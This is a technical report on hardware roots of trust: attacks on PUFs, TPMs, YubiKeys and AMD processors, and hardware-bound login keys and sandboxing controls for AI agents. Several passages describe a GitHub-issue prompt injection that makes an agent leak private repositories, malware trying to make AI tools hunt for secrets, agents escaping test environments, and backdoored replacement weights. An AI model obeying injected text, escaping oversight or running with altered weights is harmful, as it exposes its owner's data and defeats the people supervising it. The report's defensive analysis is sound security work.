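Estimates of how much data an attack needs also tend to fall. One hardened design gives each chain a different challenge. An earlier attack on a version with four chains of 64 stages needed 10 million challenge-response pairs, but *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) cut this to 80,000 in simulation. A version with five chains of 128 stages still took 40 million. For this reason, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's accuracy together with the number of pairs needed to reach it. A PUF that takes 40 million pairs to break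 may be adequate for a device that logs in twice a day, if nobody else can query it.

Some newer designs have also been broken. Fei and colleagues cite the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. They list the configurable tristate PUF among the designs not yet broken. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) presents another candidate. Decision trees and random forests learned its training data perfectly but predicted new response bits correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. This is weak evidence of security, because general-purpose learners may fail where a model of the specific circuit would succeed. Attacks on arbiter PUFs depend on such a model, which they use to convert the challenge into the values *x*ᵢ before learning begins.

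Fei and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on any particular learning program. They simulate more than a million random PUFs of one design, group those that give identical responses to the observed challenges, and check how often the PUFs in each group agree on new challenges. The method is sound, but among a million random 64-stage arbiter PUFs, hardly any two match on every challenge in a set of more than a few dozen. The test therefore shows what an attacker learns from the first few responses, not from the thousands that real attacks use.

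A more dependable defence is to pass the responses through a cryptographic hash inside the chip. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops modelling by anyone who cannot probe the chip's internal wires. But a single wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the design also needs error correction and loses much of the simplicity that made strong PUFs attractive.

### Physical copies of SRAM PUFs

Modelling does not work on an SRAM PUF, because knowing one cell's value does not help predict another's. An attacker instead has to read the cells or infer their contents from the chip's behaviour, and researchers have done both.

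Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues made what they believe was the first physical clone of a PUF (*Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, 2013). They determined the power-on values of a proof-of-concept SRAM PUF, then used a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, to edit transistors in another chip until its cells powered on with the same values. The edited chip's response was identical to the original's. Slides by Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (*Invasive PUF Analysis*, 2013) show that the team worked from the back of the chip and that its memory still functioned afterwards.

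This required physical possession of the target, specialist equipment and a second chip to edit. To copy a login key, however, attackers only need to read the values, because they can then calculate the key on any computer without a matching chip. Nedospasov and colleagues read SRAM by scanning it with a laser, which changes the current through the chip in a way that depends on the stored bits. The chip had to be at least partly powered, with its clock stopped and its current low and steady. One scan of a common microcontroller recovered about 500 bytes. That chip had features of around 600 nanometres, and another had features of around 300. Both sizes are much larger than those in an AI accelerator, so the result does not transfer directly to current server hardware.

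*On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, by Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann, from the same year, describes an attack that leaves the chip intact. It relies on the fact that SRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power. Many devices use the PUF's memory for other purposes after start-up and first overwrite it with a known pattern, such as all ones. If the power is then cut for a very short time, most cells keep the known value and a few revert to their natural start-up value. With each slightly longer cut, a few more cells revert, so the device calculates a slightly different key and its answer to a fixed query changes. An attacker who records these answers can start from the known pattern and work out the key a few bits at a time, instead of guessing it all at once.

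Oren and colleagues measured this decay on two chips made with a 65-nanometre process. In both, the cells reverted over about two milliseconds, in an order specific to the chip. They estimated that recovering a 128-bit key from a standard authentication scheme would take about 2⁵³·⁶ operations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for blind guessing. That would take one processor of the time roughly two months, and an attacker could divide the work among many. This time is calculated, not measured from a completed attack. The attacker has to control the supply voltage, know what the device writes over the PUF memory, and see answers that depend on the key. Giving the PUF its own memory prevents the attack, as does waiting for old data to decay before reading the cells. These defences add expense or delay, so cheap devices may use neither.

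Bijnens and van der Leest, writing for Synopsys, report that security laboratories and customers' teams attacked the company's product with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes, and that these attacks "have not been successful". They also report no leakage through side channels. They do not name the laboratories or chips, or say how much effort the attacks involved, so a buyer has to take the product's resistance on trust, whereas anyone can examine how the successful published attacks worked. Those attacks do not contradict the Synopsys claim, because they targeted academic test circuits, while the commercial product includes countermeasures.

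Vendors often say that a PUF is tamper-evident, meaning that opening the chip would change the transistors and destroy the key. Armknecht, Maes and colleagues observed in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions* that nobody had tested this in practice for any PUF built from ordinary chip circuits. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues later pointed out in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without affecting its SRAM PUF. They argue, correctly, that robustness conflicts with tamper evidence. Manufacturers want a PUF to produce the same key at −55 °C and at 150 °C, and a key that is stable under such changes can also remain intact when an attacker opens the chip carefully.

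### Tying AI models to devices

When a phone or camera runs an AI model locally, the weights are in its storage, where a thief can copy them. Encrypting the weights helps only if the thief cannot also copy the decryption key. A physical unclonable function (PUF) provides a key that exists only on the original device, so the copied weights would be useless elsewhere.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places the use of physically unclonable functions (PUFs) between two other ways of binding a model to hardware. One keeps the weights as ordinary data but releases them only to authorised hardware, for example an H100 in confidential mode. The other, used by the company Taalas, builds the weights permanently into the chip. The PUF approach still distributes weights as files, but they compute correctly only on the matching chip. *PDF* (2026) instead uses PUF-based fingerprints to trace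 models copied by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs.

Most devices already in use have no PUF circuit. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, survey 37 attempts to get the same effect from unmodified hardware. These "software PUFs" read a component's natural quirks or push it slightly beyond its normal limits and record the errors. One design overclocks a GPU and uses the mistakes it makes in matrix multiplication. Two GPUs' responses differed in about 56% of bits on average, and repeated readings of one GPU differed in about 10%, the same noise level as in the key calculation above. Li and Merchant compare the time each type takes to respond:

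| Source of the response | Response time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM power-on values | milliseconds to seconds | normally available only at start-up |
| Cache errors at low voltage | about 125 ms | needs control of the voltage |
| Main-memory errors at reduced access times | 3–90 ms | needs fine control of memory timing |
| Main-memory decay without refresh | 1–6 minutes | too slow for each model load |
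| Main-memory errors from repeated access | 1–2 minutes | ageing, little randomness |
| Flash memory errors | minutes | wears out the memory |
| Timing errors in processors and other circuits | microseconds | hard to control safely |
| Motion sensors | seconds | few possible challenges |

The figures come from studies with different set-ups, so they are only a rough guide to how the methods compare. Li and Merchant favour SRAM for recovering a key at start-up. They favour the millisecond main-memory method for use while a model is running, provided the device lets software change its memory timing. They found no demonstration of a processor-based design on an off-the-shelf processor.

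A more serious problem than speed is that ordinary software produces these responses, so an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to request them at will, record them, replay them or alter the helper data. A software PUF can therefore stop a thief who copies only the storage, but it offers much less protection against someone who has taken over the device. Few of the studies calculate how much secrecy remains after error correction.

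An attacker can sometimes copy a device-bound model even if the PUF key stays secret. Some schemes use the key to alter the weights, rather than encrypting them with a standard cipher, so that the model works badly on any other device. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes how to recover such a model's protected parameters by observing its accuracy. This is possible because a partly correct guess can improve accuracy, whereas a partly correct key to a good cipher produces only noise. With either kind of protection, the device must restore the correct weights to run the model, and an attacker who can read its memory at that moment can copy them without knowing the key.

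### What "unclonable" means in practice

PUFs are unclonable in the sense that nobody, including the original maker, can manufacture a second chip with the same random variations. The 2013 clone required editing individual transistors. But a remote verifier checks only the chip's answers, which an attacker can reproduce with a copied key or a good enough model of the PUF. Armknecht and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a PUF's unclonability rests on any provably hard problem, so confidence in it comes from failed attacks, as it does for most ciphers.

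For an AI server's identity, an SRAM PUF is best understood as a way to store a key. An attacker who examines the unpowered chip finds nothing useful, which is an advantage over storing the key in fuses. While the chip is running, the derived key needs the same protection as any other key.

Enrolling the chip again after a theft, with a new random key and new helper data, does not stop an attacker who has read the power-on values. The attacker can combine those values with the new helper data, which is public, to calculate the new key. The chip therefore needs replacing unless it can switch to memory cells that the attacker has not read.

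## How an AI agent logs in with a hardware-bound key

Most AI agents do not yet have a key stored in a chip. They log in with whatever tokens they find on the computer where they run, and other programs on that computer can usually read them too.

### Tokens that any program can read

A coding agent on a developer's laptop starts with the developer's own access. Ganesan says this typically includes an SSH key, a cloud provider profile, a GitHub token and a token for publishing software packages. Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to reach outside tools. An MCP server is a program that connects the model to one service, such as a database, and it usually needs a credential for that service. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), most servers take the credential from the command line or from environment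 variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. These values often come from a configuration file, which the application running the agent may leave unprotected.

GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). It partly blames popular setup guides, which tell users to put their keys in those files.

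For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) had a language model read the README files of 5,205 open-source repositories to find out which credentials MCP servers require. About 88% of the servers needed a credential. Some 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, short-lived tokens. The model could not classify the other 26.4%, so static secrets made up about 86% of the cases it could classify. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers. README files also show what their authors recommend, which may differ from what users do, and Skverer's employer sells a remedy. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference between static secrets and OAuth.

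In the Nx theft of August 2025, malware uploaded the secrets it found to new public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 1,079 repositories containing secrets and assumed that each came from a different machine. About half of the 2,349 secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. On 366 systems, the malware also tried to make AI tools search for secrets, but only 95 wrote the requested file. Some tools explicitly refused.

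A day later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. They probably did this through GitHub's API, with no need to return to the infected machines. Cleaning a machine afterwards is also harder than deleting one file. In data from a later attack, the Shai-Hulud 2 worm, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places on 6,943 machines, an average of about nine places per secret.

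### A separate service that holds the keys

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, adapts the passkeys that people use to log in to websites. A passkey is a private key stored on a phone or laptop, and each website has a different one. The browser determines which site the user is on, so a fake bank site cannot obtain a login for the real bank. An agent cannot simply use its owner's passkeys, because each login requires a human gesture such as a fingerprint.

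The design puts the agent's keys in a separate background service, the authenticator, which uses the computer's secure hardware. Another program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections. The design treats the agent as untrusted, including its model and every program it starts. The agent can request an action but never receives a private key.

Before an agent can use a service such as GitHub, it has to register:

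1. The runtime contacts the service, which returns a fresh random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in secure hardware for this agent and this service only. It also produces an attestation that includes the random number.
3. The authenticator shows a human what the agent would be allowed to do. The human approves this by signing a document called a mandate with an ordinary passkey.
4. The service checks the attestation and the human's signature, then stores the agent's public key under the human's account. It can later revoke this key without affecting the human's own login.

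A mandate names the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the minimum level of hardware protection and an expiry date. For example, it might let an agent read one repository and push changes to it until Friday, but require fresh approval for every published release. Existing passkeys can sign mandates unmodified. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website; to sign a mandate, it uses the mandate's hash as the challenge. The human can't read the mandate's terms from the hash, so they have to trust the program that displays the text.

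When the agent later wants to use the service, the login goes like this:

1. The model asks for an action, such as opening a pull request (a proposed change to a repository).
2. The runtime connects to the service and receives a challenge. It takes the service's address from the encrypted connection, not from anything the model has written.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and covers both the service and the action.
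4. If the mandate requires fresh approval, the human's device displays a summary of the action. The human's passkey signs a hash of this particular request, so nobody can reuse the approval for another.
5. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the service's address, the action, the mandate's hash and the level of hardware protection.
6. The service checks all of this and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

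The second step protects against phishing. Suppose a web page directs the agent to log in at a fake copy of GitHub. The runtime reads the fake site's actual address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. Even if the fake site forwards a challenge from the real GitHub, the agent cannot produce a signature for GitHub's address.

An agent can pass part of its work to another agent if its mandate allows this. The second agent gets its own key and a mandate that must be narrower than the first agent's. The same rule applies when work starts on a laptop and continues in the cloud. The cloud agent gets its own key, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. Each cloud key lasts for a single task.

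Ganesan has not built a full implementation of the design and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. He argues informally that it would have blocked three of five known kinds of attack, including the Nx theft, and contained the other two. He reasons that the Nx malware would have found no credentials on disk to steal, but that would be true only if developers also removed their own tokens from their disks. The malware also looked for cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which a hardware-bound key for the agent would not protect.

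Another gap is that some services support none of the required standards. For these, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token and use it on the agent's behalf. The authenticator doesn't give the model the token, but a thief who obtained it elsewhere could still use it from any machine.

### Four levels of assurance

Hardware makers use different attestation formats, and few websites would want to interpret them all. The Agent Authenticator therefore translates them into four levels:

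| Level | Where the key is | Protection of the agent's software | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | ordinary software | none | key in a file |
| AL1 | operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud identity alone | none | software key store |
| AL2 | dedicated secure hardware | none | TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | trusted execution environment (TEE) | isolated from the host, with the runtime measured | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX |

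A service can then write a rule, such as requiring AL2 and human approval to publish a package. AL2 improves on AL0 most against malware that copies files, because an AL2 key has no file to copy. AL3 also makes it harder for someone who controls the host to change what the agent runs.

The single scale combines how well the hardware protects the key with how well it protects the software. AL3 protects the software better but may protect the key less well, because attacks on server memory such as TEE.fail threaten keys in a TEE but not keys inside a separate TPM chip. A service mainly worried about physical theft might therefore prefer some AL2 devices to some AL3 ones, but it cannot express that preference with a rule that sets only a minimum level. AL2 also needs a definition of "TPM" that excludes virtual ones.

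### Binding a token to a key

After the agent logs in, the service issues an access token, which the agent sends with each request. If it is an ordinary bearer token, an attacker can copy it and use the session without the key.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published in 2023, prevents an attacker from using a stolen access token. The service writes a hash of the client's public key into the token. With each request, the client sends a signed statement that gives the request's address, the time and a unique number. The service checks that the signature is valid and that the key matches the hash in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot sign the statement for a new request without the client's private key.

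DPoP does not require hardware. If the private key is in a file next to the token, malware can take both. Ganesan's design uses the agent's hardware-bound key, so a copied token is useless without the chip. The hardware therefore has to sign every request as well as the original login. An agent may make hundreds of requests during one task, and the resulting slowdown can't be measured without an implementation.

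### Other ways to identify an agent

Many companies already identify software without permanent passwords. They give each running program, or *workload*, a name and a signed document that expires soon. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE, which Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend for agents inside companies. Its main implementation, SPIRE, checks which program is asking before it issues the document. Engineers call this check "workload attestation". Software can do it with information from the operating system, so it does not necessarily show that any key is in hardware.

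The signed document is either a certificate, whose holder can prove possession of a private key, or a token, which the program sends without such proof. OpenAI accepts the token, but not the certificate, in exchange for short-lived access to its models. Customers therefore no longer need to store permanent OpenAI keys, but someone who copies the token before it expires may still be able to exchange it.

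The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, is extending this approach to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes combining existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. The draft treats agents as workloads and, according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". By November the working group had adopted it under the name AIMS. It is still a work in progress, but it is further along than Drake's registry, which is still an individual draft. Ganesan points out that AIMS does not tie an agent's key to a device or to a human's passkey. A separate IETF draft, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, was due to expire on 1 September.

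In the United States, NIST invited comments on whether to tie an agent's identity to specific hardware and how to enforce this, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project will begin with agents inside companies and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. It is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples. The guide had not yet been published in late August, when the project's leaders recommended DPoP and SPIFFE as available starting points in a NIST post, *Back to the Future*.

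Nvidia has gone further in building a product, although the product is mainly for controlling agents, not identifying them. Nvidia (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, citing recent reports from AI companies that agents had escaped their test environments. The software part, OpenShell, is open source and runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor outside each sandbox checks the agent's requests. Nvidia's *OpenShell* page explains that the supervisor also holds the real credentials and adds them to a request only after it passes the checks. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

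This arrangement keeps secrets away from the model, but the secrets may still be ordinary API keys. If one leaks from the supervisor or the service, it works anywhere. The platform's own identity check also relies on software by default. Nvidia's *Access Control* documentation describes a gateway on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The gateway compares the supervisor's identity with the records from when the sandbox was set up, and issues the supervisor a token if they match. SPIFFE is optional and is used to obtain tokens for outside services, not for this check.

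The platform does use special hardware, but for enforcement. A program called Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 network card, separately from the processor that runs the agent. Nvidia (2026) says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes this hardware monitoring as optional. Sentry could cut off a misbehaving agent even if its key is valid, which an identity system alone would not do.

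### What happens if someone copies the weights?

An intruder who copies an agent's weights, configuration and access tokens from a company's server can run the agent on another computer. The copy can do everything the original's model can do. If the original used an API key, the copy can also log in to the same services straight away.

If an intruder copies an agent that uses a hardware-bound key, the copy cannot log in because it has no private key with which to sign the service's challenge. The intruder cannot use a stolen DPoP token for the same reason. The intruder could create a new key in another genuine chip, but in Ganesan's design the service would not accept that key until the human account holder had signed a mandate for it.

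The key protects the account, but an intruder who has the model's weights can still use them with other accounts or without one. An intruder who keeps access to the original server may also be able to request signatures from its chip without copying the key.

### What if the machine is genuine but the model is not?

If the intruder stays on the original server and replaces the weights with a version trained to add security flaws to the code it writes, the login still succeeds at AL2. The mandate is unchanged, and the chip signs for whichever model sends the request.

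Detecting the change requires a measurement of the software that covers the weights. AL3 by itself guarantees only that the runtime is measured. One way to cover the weights as well is to include their expected hash in the program that loads them, so that it loads only a file with that hash. To load altered weights, an intruder would then have to change the program, which would change its measurement. In the cloud version of Ganesan's design, a key service releases the agent's keys only if the measurements match, so the altered agent would have no key to log in with.

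Attestation can verify the model only if the model runs on the machine that produces the attestation. Many coding agents run on a laptop but send their prompts to a model in somebody else's data centre. A perfect measurement of the laptop would cover the program that sends the prompts but not the model, so it would stay the same if the provider replaced the model. To detect the replacement, the service would need separate evidence from the provider's machines. Ganesan mentions a draft protocol, PTV, that ties an agent's identity to TPM-backed attestation of its model and policy. Even then, a model that was already flawed when it was approved would have the approved hash.

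### What if the genuine agent reads the wrong text?

In 2025, an attacker could hide instructions for AI agents in an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue would then read its owner's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. This is called prompt injection. The attacker did not need to steal a token, because the agent already had a valid one that covered every repository its owner could reach.

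No key can stop this kind of attack. The machine is genuine and the software is unaltered, so the signature and measurements are correct. Moving the token into a chip would have ensured that the right agent was using it, but that agent would still have published the private files.

A mandate can limit the damage: if it covers only the public repository, the authenticator refuses to sign a request to read a private one. Ganesan accepts that an attacker can still misuse whatever the mandate permits. For example, an agent might have permission to read one private repository and to comment on a public one. An attacker could inject text that instructs the agent to copy the private code into a comment, and the mandate would allow both steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that separately authorised actions can add up in this way to something nobody approved. Requiring human approval for every public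 comment might stop the leak, if the reviewer notices the code. Another solution is to give the two permissions to separate agents that cannot pass text to each other, but many useful tasks need an agent with both.

### Approval, privacy and dependence on vendors

Human approval is the design's last defence against a misled agent, but people get tired of approving things. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop. If an agent asks too often, its owner learns to click "allow" without reading. Ganesan replies that a mandate limits approval to a few listed actions and that the prompt shows exactly what the human is signing. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which the human approves a "flight plan" for the whole task in advance.

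Both replies reduce prompts by giving the agent more freedom between prompts. A broader mandate means fewer interruptions but leaves more room for prompt injection. The right balance depends on how carefully people read the prompts, which Ganesan acknowledges needs user studies. Until someone does those studies, it is unwise to count human approval as a reliable barrier. Ganesan claims that approval would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm from publishing packages, but that is true only if developers would have noticed and refused.

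Another objection is that an attestation can identify a particular chip and so make tracking easier, as a TPM's endorsement key does. The design uses a different key for each service and can send the assurance level instead of the full hardware evidence. This helps, but whoever checks the full evidence could still do the tracking. If a mandate lists several services, each of them would also see the others. Ganesan leaves stronger protection, such as anonymous credentials, for future work. Privacy is also limited because the design is meant to connect every agent with a named human. This is usually desirable for a company's agents, but a private user may not want it.

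The dependence on vendors is harder to remove. AL2 and AL3 are reliable only if the chip maker or cloud company certifies its hardware honestly and protects its signing keys. Ganesan's levels let a service write rules without naming vendors, but whoever assigns the levels still has to decide which vendors to trust. Accepting many vendors gives users more choice, but an attacker needs only one whose certificates are easy to abuse. A company can avoid some of this dependence by issuing identities through its own SPIFFE system, but it then has to trust its administrators, and outside services have to trust the company.

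## Recovering a key from a security chip by measurement or induced error

A chip that never outputs its private key can still leak information about it when signing. Each signature takes a certain time, draws a varying current and gives off weak radio waves. If any of these depends on the secret numbers in the calculation, an attacker can measure it to learn about the key, which is called a side-channel attack. An attacker can also disturb a chip while it checks its firmware, causing an error that makes it run the attacker's program. Researchers have used both methods to copy keys from laptops, servers and login devices.

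### One secret number per signature

The measurement attacks in this section target the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which many TPMs and security keys use. The private key is a whole number *d*, smaller than a large public number *n*. For every signature, the chip picks a new random number *k*, called the nonce. The attacks exploit the need to keep *k* secret forever. A verifier's challenge is often called a nonce too, but it can be public.

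From *k* the chip calculates a number *r*, the first half of the signature. Nobody can feasibly work back from *r* to *k*. If *h* is the hash of the message, the second half is

*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*)/*k* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Dividing by *k* means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by *k*. Everyone who sees the signature knows *h*, *r*, *s* and *n*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so the signature alone does not give away the key. But anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation:

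*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*

In a small example, *n* = 23, *d* = 7, *k* = 5, *r* = 3 and *h* = 10, though a real *r* would come from an elliptic curve. The chip computes 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. It then divides by 5 and gets *s* = 20, because 20 × 5 = 100 also leaves 8. An attacker who knows this one nonce, *k*, can compute 20 × 5 − 10 = 90, which leaves 21, and then 21/3 = 7, which is the private key *d*.

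Partial knowledge of several nonces is enough too. Suppose the attacker knows only that *k* was 5 or less, and has a second signature from the same key with *r* = 9, *h* = 4 and *s* = 22, whose nonce was also 5 or less. Each possible nonce implies a different private key:

| If the nonce was | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private key implied by the first signature | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
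| Private key implied by the second signature | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |

Only 7 appears in both rows, so the attacker has the key without knowing either nonce in advance.

Real keys often have 256 bits, which allows far too many possible keys to list, but the same principle applies. If an attacker can tell that a nonce begins with four zero bits, the signature made with it rules out about 15 of every 16 possible keys. About 64 such signatures should in principle be enough to identify the key, since 64 × 4 = 256. A technique called lattice reduction can then find the key that fits all the signatures without trying every candidate.

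### Timing a TPM

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that two widely used TPMs signed faster when the nonce began with zeros, because they skipped those zeros as a person multiplying by 0047 would. One was Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a small processor in the chipset, and the other was a separate chip made by STMicroelectronics. The researchers requested many signatures, timed them, and kept those whose timing suggested that the nonce began with zeros. They recovered the Intel key 92% of the time from 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zeros. When the nonces began with eight zeros, 35 signatures were enough.

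Short nonces are rare, so the attacker has to collect many more signatures than the calculation uses:

| TPM | Attacker's access | Signatures collected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | control of the operating system | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel | an ordinary program on the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel | network connection to a VPN server | 44,032 | about 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics | control of the operating system | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

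None of this required laboratory equipment. The network attack copied a key from a machine that the attacker could only send messages to. The attack worked on a local network with a single switch, and a busier or longer connection would make the timings harder to measure.

These results weaken the argument that malware can use a hardware-bound key only while the malware remains on the machine. On the vulnerable Intel TPMs, an ordinary program could have extracted the key after less than half an hour of requests.

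Intel released a firmware update in November 2019. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip, which Moghimi and colleagues tested and found resistant to their attacks. Computers that never received Intel's update or that have an uncorrected STMicroelectronics chip are still exposed. The team also tested a Nuvoton TPM, whose ECDSA timing was constant, and an Infineon TPM, whose timing varied, though they found no way to exploit the variation.

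### EUCLEAK: listening to one step of the calculation

Five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract a private key from Infineon's chips. The formula for *s* requires a division by *k*, which Infineon's software performed with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a long series of divisions with remainders. The number and duration of these steps depend on the numbers involved, and Roche could see the individual steps in the signal from a small electromagnetic probe placed over the chip. The software first multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but that number was small enough to find by searching. Roche could therefore recover the disguised value, search for the random number, and obtain *k* and the private key.

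He demonstrated the complete attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a security key that people plug into a computer or phone to log in. It took:

- physical possession of the device, with its plastic case open, for a few minutes of recording
- about a day of calculation afterwards, which Roche thinks more engineering could cut to less than an hour
- equipment costing about €10,000, although he recorded the YubiKey with an oscilloscope that cost roughly €30,000 more

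These figures leave out the research, which took two years with long breaks. Roche worked out how Infineon's software behaved by practising on a similar smart card that let him choose the private keys. A later attacker can start from his published results. A YubiKey has a different private key for each website, so the attacker needs a separate recording for each account. The owner may notice that somebody has opened the case, unless the thief repairs it well.

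All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7, released in May 2024, are vulnerable. Yubico made their firmware impossible to update, so the only complete fix is a new device. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31724 · Yubico · Yubikey 5 Series+1* (2024) also lists YubiHSM 2 devices, which protect server keys, as vulnerable if their firmware is older than version 2.4.0.

It is less certain that Infineon's TPMs are vulnerable. Roche lists the SLB96xx TPMs as affected. He saw what appeared to be the same algorithm in the signal from a recent Infineon TPM, but he did not extract a key from one. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that its TPMs were vulnerable. The company had a working fix by July 2024, but Roche expects most chips already in use to keep the old software until their owners replace the chips.

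NinjaLab, Roche's company, still advises using an affected security key rather than none, because such keys protect against phishing and the attack requires physical access. This is sensible advice for most people, but the risk is greater for someone whose key authorises AI agents, as in the Agent Authenticator design, because a thief who cloned it could approve their own agent.

### What the certificates had tested

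Both the STMicroelectronics TPM and the Infineon chips had security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, an independent laboratory examines a product and a certification body issues the certificate. Two ratings from this scheme are easy to confuse:

- The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product's design, documentation and testing. A plus sign means that the product also met some requirements from beyond its level.
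- The vulnerability assessment level (AVA_VAN), from 1 to 5, describes how capable an attacker the laboratory assumed when it tried to break the product. Level 5 assumes an attacker with considerable skill, time and equipment.

A high EAL therefore does not mean a product is proportionally harder to break. The US standard FIPS 140-2 uses a different scale, on which Level 2 requires physical tampering to leave visible signs but does not require the device to withstand an attacker with a probe.

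The STMicroelectronics TPM had EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The Common Criteria requirements for TPMs include resistance to timing attacks, so the laboratory should have caught the leak that Moghimi and colleagues found. Infineon's chips and the vulnerable part of their software passed about 80 evaluations over 14 years, at AVA_VAN 4 for the TPMs and AVA_VAN 5 for the others. The laboratories could read Infineon's source code, while Roche had to infer the algorithm from the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

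A certificate records that a particular laboratory did not find a practical attack on a particular version within the limits of its evaluation. This is useful evidence, and finding EUCLEAK took years of expert work. But repeated certificates for similar products are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because evaluators may overlook the same flaw.

### Making AMD's processor accept the wrong firmware

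Fault attacks can work even when the signature calculation has no flaw. AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which manages confidential VMs and signs their attestations. When the Secure Processor starts, permanent code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a stored value. The Secure Processor then uses that key to check the rest of its firmware.

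Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, briefly lowered the supply voltage during this comparison. Most attempts failed, and the equipment automatically restarted the processor and tried again, about 1,100 times an hour. Occasionally the error made the processor accept the researchers' public key and run their firmware. This worked on the three generations of AMD server chips then available (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). Once the researchers had found the right settings for a chip, the average time to succeed ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours. The main equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for writing to the flash chip.

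The researchers' firmware could read the secrets that the processor uses to derive its attestation keys. As proof, they published signatures of their paper's title that anyone can check with public keys from AMD's servers.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from such a leak with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), an attestation key introduced for Zen 3 that depends on the firmware's version numbers. In simplified form, the chip hashes a secret from its fuses 255 − *v* times to produce the secret for firmware version *v*. The version 10 secret has therefore been hashed 245 times, and the version 11 secret 244 times. Hashing the version 11 secret once more gives the version 10 secret, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the version 11 secret from the version 10 secret. A leak from old firmware should therefore leave the keys of newer firmware safe.

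The researchers gave their own firmware the version number 255. The chip then supplied secrets from which they could calculate the attestation key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

An attacker can buy an AMD server, extract its key, and use the key to sign false attestation reports for a computer anywhere, even if the victim's server is in a locked building. AMD played down the danger because the attack requires physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. The researchers disputed this, and they were right about attestation, because the attacker needs physical access only to a server they own. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers had to regard attestation on all three generations as broken.

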